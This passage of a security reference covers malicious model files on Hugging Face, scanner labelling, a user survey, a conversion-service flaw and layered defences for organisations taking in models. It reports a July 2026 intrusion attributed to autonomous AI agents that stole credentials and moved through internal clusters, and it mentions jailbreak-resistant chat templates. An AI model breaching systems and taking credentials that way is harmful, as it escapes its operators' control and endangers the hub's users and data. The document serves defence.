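Digregorio and colleagues cite a report that Protect AI had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models across the wider hub by April 2025. Most of those models were probably harmless, since malicious files were rare in the studies that examined them closely. A hub could avoid blocking many harmless models by blocking only files with clear evidence of an attack, such as a working reverse shell, and using warnings for the rest.

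Warnings are useful only if the labels are accurate. Hugging Face shows the most severe result from its scanners as the file's overall label. Three of the files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded as a test show how this rule works:

| Test file | PickleScan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious .keras file that names a command-running function | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
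| Harmless .keras file with a Lambda layer | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious skops file | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

The rule worked well for the malicious Keras file because one scanner caught what the others missed, but it also meant that one scanner's false alarm determined the label of the harmless Keras file. No scanner could analyse the skops file, so "Not checked" would have been accurate and would have given the user a reason to be careful.

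### How security wording affects trust

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed model users to find out whether words such as "safe" change how people judge a risk. They recruited 62 participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them the study was about security. They analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

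Participants saw four short scripts for loading a shared model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch, and rated how comfortable they would be with each from 1 to 10. They chose reasons for any discomfort from a list that included security risks, biased data and ethical concerns.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants concerned about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
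| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Neither increase in comfort is likely to be due to chance. The researchers compared each person's two ratings using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the setting made no difference, a change as large as the one for Keras would occur about three times in a billion, and the one for PyTorch about five times in a thousand.

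With the protection off, both libraries allow a file to run arbitrary code, yet far more participants worried about Keras than about PyTorch. The setting names may explain this, since `safe_mode=False` suggests danger, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. If so, a well-chosen name can warn users as well as reassure them.

Participants were right to prefer `safe_mode=True`, which does block some attacks, but many trusted it too much. Of the 44 who did not work mainly in cybersecurity, only four still worried about code execution, even though the researchers had found several ways to bypass the setting. Hubs that integrate security scanners, such as Hugging Face, also reassured participants, 39 of the 53 saying that using one would make them more comfortable.

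The researchers call these results indicative rather than representative, because the sample was small. A significance test also can't correct for who chose to answer. The PyTorch scripts differed in more than the setting's name, since participants learned that `weights_only=True` would require them to get the model's code separately, possibly from a shared source. That may have made the option less reassuring. People might also act differently from how they answered the survey when they need a particular model for their work.

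Even so, the survey weakens the case for leaving the final check to users. A library or hub that calls something safe makes its users less likely to check it themselves, so it should take more responsibility for making sure the claim is true.

### When the hub opens the file

A hub also opens strangers' files on its own machines, for example to convert a model or run it for visitors. It faces the same dangers as any other user, but a successful attacker may be able to reach many publishers at once. Wiz's researchers used a pickle to run code in Hugging Face's sandboxed environments and found weaknesses there, which Hugging Face says it has fixed.

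HiddenLayer reported a flaw with a wider potential reach on 21 February 2024. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* concerns the service that converted pickled PyTorch models to safetensors, which worked as follows:

1. Someone entered the name of any public repository.
2. The service opened the repository's PyTorch file with `torch.load`, without restrictions.
3. It saved the weights as a safetensors file.
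4. An official account, SFconvertbot, offered the new file to the repository's owner in a pull request.

A malicious pickle could therefore run its code in step 2. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the safetensors audit, had already listed this weakness. Hugging Face then added a warning, but it protected only people who ran the conversion script themselves. The online service used the same loading code without asking anyone.

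HiddenLayer's researchers confirmed that a model they submitted could run code on the live service and contact an outside server. They concluded from the service's code that the same container held the bot's access token, which an attacker could have used to send pull requests to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. The researchers say they did not take the token. They also built a similar application and found that injected code stayed active for later visitors. An attacker might therefore have been able to tamper with every model converted afterwards, but the researchers did not try this on the real service.

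Publishers had good reason to accept the bot's changes, because it was an official account offering a safer format. By then it had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One was to a Google image model with about 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. These figures indicate how much damage an attacker could have done. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model but left open whether anyone had already used the flaw.

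The container seems to have protected Hugging Face's other systems, but it could not protect a token stored inside it. A safer service would convert each pickle in a new container without the token, then pass the safetensors file to a separate program that sends the pull request. The existing service could also have used PyTorch's restricted loader, which had been available since 2022.

### The July 2026 intrusion

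Attackers got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes datasets for the hub: a loader that ran Python code supplied with a dataset, and a flaw that let a template in the dataset's configuration run code. Model repositories have had the same two problems, with remote code and chat templates that run outside a sandbox.

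The code first ran on one processing machine. The intruder then obtained credentials and used them to reach several internal clusters. Hugging Face described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents but did not yet know which model the agents used. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the hub). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. When it published the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

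Hugging Face closed both routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. After the intrusion spread over a weekend, the company changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

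According to the disclosure, Hugging Face detected the intrusion by monitoring its own systems for unusual activity. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, also credits this kind of monitoring rather than perimeter defences.

Hubs should keep scanning uploads, but these incidents show that they need to process them more carefully. A scanner that lists a pickle's opcodes without executing them avoids the conversion service's mistake. But if an attacker could change the hub's files or labels, its warnings could no longer be trusted. Libraries and users therefore need some checks that don't depend on the hub, such as restricted loading or a publisher's signature.

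### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to manufacturers of software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, Article 14 requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the act's other duties, including a requirement for secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027.

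The act therefore comes closest to supporting the view that the library should stop a malicious file, but only for software supplied commercially. It largely exempts non-commercial open-source developers, and it gives lighter duties to organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. Its recitals state that hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as making it available on the market, so the act contains no general duty for a hub to inspect every uploaded model.

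### Evidence that could settle the question

Studies of malicious models mostly count files, but deciding who should stop them requires knowing what happened to the people who loaded them. Incident records would need to include the file's label when the victim downloaded it, the library version and settings, and any warning the victim dismissed. If most victims loaded files that the hub had already flagged, more scanning would achieve little, and the hub should consider blocking such files. If most attacks succeeded because a library switched off its own restrictions, library developers would be the right people to act. If victims usually overrode both a warning and a safe default, users would have to rely on their own sandboxes for the remaining protection.

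Hugging Face could also measure how many people see its labels. It displays them on web pages, but many programs download models by name without opening a page. If most downloads of "caution" files come from such programs, the library would have to fetch the label and show it to the user, or refuse to load the file. For downloads through the website, the hub could show a stronger warning to a random half of visitors and compare how many in each group still download the file.

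Researchers could test the library's role by studying PyTorch's change of default in January 2025. They could count how many public projects added `weights_only=False` after upgrading to version 2.6, and how many of those could have loaded their files safely with a short allowlist instead.

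## How the controls combine when an organisation takes in a model

An organisation can check a model at several points between the hub and its production server, so no single control has to catch everything. Suppose a company wants a 7-billion-parameter language model to draft replies to customers. It finds one on Hugging Face, but the publisher offers the weights only as a pickle file.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance for organisations that take in AI models, together with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance describes most of the available controls but leaves each organisation to decide which to prioritise and how to apply them.

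### Choosing the repository and fixing the version

The company should start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub, as Cornelißen advises, because a search by name can lead to an imitation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that was among the hub's top trending repositories. The copy used OpenAI's description almost word for word. It had 667 likes, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that its likes and downloads were almost certainly inflated.

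The publisher's account history is better evidence. Mir2k, who published the GGUF trojan in November 2026, had a new account with twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

Once the company has chosen a repository, it downloads one full commit with a tool that only copies files. It verifies the publisher's signature if there is one, records each file's SHA-256 hash and puts the files in an internal registry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of approved versions and testing each new version before approving it. Servers that load only from the registry are safe from later changes on the hub, but the hashes can't show that the first download was harmless. The main drawback is that the company must repeat the review for every update, which will tempt it to keep old versions for longer.

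### Refusing or converting the pickle

Official sources differ on how significant the drawbacks of safer formats are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends non-executable weight formats, "immutable graph formats" and weights-only loading, and says these rarely have significant downsides. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, in the copy supplied with version 2.6.0, describes safetensors as the safest choice but also the most restricted in what it supports. PyTorch's description is more accurate for older models, because PyTorch's allowlist refuses some popular pickle files. Immutability also doesn't make a graph safe, since a TensorFlow SavedModel's graph can read the user's files without being changed.

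The cheapest policy is to refuse pickle and choose another model. If the company needs this one, it can convert the weights to safetensors in a disposable sandbox. The following program, `convert.py`, works for a file that contains only named tensors:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("/in/pytorch_model.bin",
                     map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
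copies = {name: w.clone().contiguous()
          for name, w in weights.items()}
save_file(copies, "/out/model.safetensors",
          metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

The program copies each tensor because safetensors does not allow two names to share the same bytes. At two bytes per number, this model's weights take up 14 GB, so the conversion needs at least 28 GB of memory.

The company runs the program in a container, using an image called `converter` that it has built beforehand with PyTorch, safetensors and the script:

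```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
    --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
    -v "$PWD/in:/in:ro" -v "$PWD/out:/out" \
    converter python /convert.py
```

The container has no network connection and is deleted when the program ends. It can read the company's files only in the `in` and `out` folders, and can change them only in `out`. Neither folder nor the image should contain credentials, such as the bot token that put Hugging Face's conversion service at risk.

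If the restricted loader refuses the file, an engineer can review the class missing from the loader's allowlist and add it, or set `weights_only=False` inside the sandbox. The second option lets a hostile pickle run commands there, so a disposable virtual machine is a better choice than a container.

The company must also distrust everything in `out`. It should take only `model.safetensors`, check that it is a regular file, not a symbolic link to something on the host, and open it with the safetensors loader. Conversion can damage a model, so an engineer should compare the old and new versions on some test prompts, running the old one only in the sandbox.

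### Checking for unused bytes

The safetensors loader already checks the converted file for data hidden at the end, but a GGUF file needs a separate check. The Hong Kong reporter 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Düzgün's tool gguf-radar can inspect the beginning and end of a file on the hub without downloading all of it. This check takes little time and would have found Mir2k's trojan, though someone should review the tool's code before using it.

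The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to break up malware hidden in the weights, though this often makes the model perform somewhat worse. A company that follows this advice has to verify any signature first and record a new hash afterwards. The benefit seems small for most companies, because malware in the weights does nothing until another program extracts it.

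### Reading the configuration and the chat template

A reviewer can search the configuration and the list of files for signs that the loader might import code.

| What the reviewer finds | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A `.py` file | A library may import it. The maintainers of Diffusers, quoted by The Hacker News, advise checking subfolders such as `unet/` and `scheduler/` too |
| `auto_map` in `config.json` | The model needs Python code from a repository |
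| `_attn_implementation_internal` with a value like `owner/name` | OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* describes how older versions of Transformers downloaded and ran code from the repository named there |
| `_target_`, or a module name beside a function name | The loader may import and call whatever the file names |

Checking `config.json` for known dangerous fields takes a few minutes per model, but it can miss a dangerous field that nobody has reported yet. Some harmless fields also look suspicious, such as `_name_or_path`, which usually records where a model came from. For a common architecture, the company can instead write a new `config.json` with only the fields it understands. This is safer but takes longer, and a wrong value can stop the model from working.

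In a safetensors repository, the chat template is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, according to Düzgün. Pillar Security (2025) recommends inspecting GGUF files directly for unexpected conditions and hidden instructions, because the hub's page may show a different template. It makes sense to inspect separate template files in the same way.

The company can also replace the template with the original developer's or write a stricter one. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes a template that removes role markers from users' text and clearly separates that text from the instructions. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it improved refusals of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) by an average of 12.5% across seven models, without worsening answers to harmless requests. The test combined two changes, so it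 doesn't show how much the template contributed. A new template also needs testing, because a wrong marker can confuse the model.

### Loading the model and watching it

The production server loads the approved copy from its own disk:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/models/reply-drafter", use_safetensors=True,
    local_files_only=True, trust_remote_code=False)
```

The first setting makes Transformers refuse pickled weights. The second stops it from fetching the model's files from the hub, and the third blocks remote code. CVE-2026-4372 bypassed that last setting, so the company also needs patched libraries and a firewall that blocks outgoing connections.

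One upgrade is seldom enough. The fixes for CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747 and CVE-2026-4372 together require at least PyTorch 2.10.0 and Transformers 5.3.0.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) then described another flaw, CVE-2026-80047, in which Transformers saved a repository's code before checking whether the user had consented. CERT/CC advises users not to call `load_custom_generate()` on untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the folder where Transformers stores downloaded Python modules. The notice links to Transformers 5.17.0, which presumably contains the fix.

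Someone at the company therefore has to keep reading security notices, and the company has to choose serving software that still receives fixes. TorchServe's developers plan no more security patches, according to its documentation.

The official sources also differ on what should happen after the first checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to validate models when they retrieve them and then monitor their performance. It recommends isolated systems for testing outside data but does not repeat this for models. PyTorch's advice to use a sandbox is safer for a stranger's model, because a payload may stay dormant through every test. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the malware in the fake OpenAI repository looked for signs of virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers.

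In production, the model should run under an account that can do little more than read the model's files and answer requests. Some servers also need protection from their users. SoylentNews' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* warns that Ollama's interface has no built-in login and recommends putting a firewall and an authentication proxy in front of it.

Monitoring is easier on a server that does only one job. A model server normally starts the same few processes and does not need to open a command shell or contact an unknown address, so either event should trigger an immediate alarm. The alarm can reveal an attack that every earlier check missed, but only after the attack has begun, and the organisation must pay someone to respond at any hour.

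### Nine flaws and attacks against six controls

The ratings below are this reference's own reasoning, not test results. Each assumes that the company used only that control, before anyone had fixed the flaw:

- The sandbox has no network connection and no credentials.
- The restricted loader is whatever restriction the library offered.
- The scanners are those the hub ran.
- The data-only policy accepts weights only as safetensors or GGUF.
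- The memory-safe parser reads the same file as the original parser.
- Verification accepts only complete repositories signed by publishers on the company's list.

"Limited" means that the control reduces the damage or catches only some versions of the attack.

| Flaw or attack | Sandbox | Restricted loader | Scanner | Data-only format | Memory-safe parser | Verified publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
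| nullifAI pickles | Limited | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch's TorchScript bypass | Limited | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2026-24747, PyTorch memory bug | Limited | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2025-1550, Keras configuration | Limited | Missed | Limited | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2026-4372, Transformers configuration | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
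| CVE-2026-44827, Diffusers `None.py` | Limited | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers race | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| CVE-2026-27940, GGUF overflow | Limited | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| GGUF malware of November 2026 | Limited | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped |

A sandbox usually only limits an attack, but it stops CVE-2026-4372 and the Diffusers race because both need the loader to download something while it runs. If the company had already copied a folder containing the attacker's code, an old version of Diffusers could still run that code inside the sandbox.

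A memory-safe parser does not prevent the memory corruption in CVE-2026-24747, because the corruption seems to have happened outside the parser, in PyTorch's compiled tensor code.

The Keras and Transformers attacks both use a JSON configuration. The data-only policy stops the Keras attack because it rejects the whole `.keras` file, but it doesn't stop the Transformers attack because a model with safetensors weights still needs its `config.json`.

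Verification stops all nine attacks in the table because in each one the publisher is a stranger. It would also make the company reject the model in the example unless a publisher on its list had signed it. Verification would fail if someone took over a listed publisher's signing account.

The scanner column makes scanners look less effective than they are, because researchers usually write about the attacks that scanners miss. The nullifAI models, for example, seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Most of the other "Missed" ratings are guesses based on what the scanners inspect. The Keras attack is rated "Limited" because one of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the researchers' test file.

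### A shorter version for one laptop

Someone with one laptop can skip the registry and the conversion container. The following steps provide much of the protection with little work:

1. Follow the link on the developer's website and choose a safetensors or GGUF file. If only a pickle is available, choose another model.
2. Update the program that runs the model, and leave `trust_remote_code` off. SoylentNews reports that Ollama for Windows versions 0.12.10 to 0.22.0 have an updater flaw that can plant a program to run at the next login.
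3. Run the model under a separate user account that has no access to private documents, passwords or keys, and turn off the network if the model doesn't need it.
4. Never paste a command from the model into a terminal, and make any agent ask before it runs one. 黃 reports both as expert advice after the November attacks.

If a suspicious command has run, the user should disconnect the laptop and change passwords from a clean device. Infosecurity Magazine adds that users should also treat their browser sessions as stolen, since session cookies can let a thief bypass two-factor login. If the trojan ran, Cornelißen recommends saving any evidence and then reinstalling the system.
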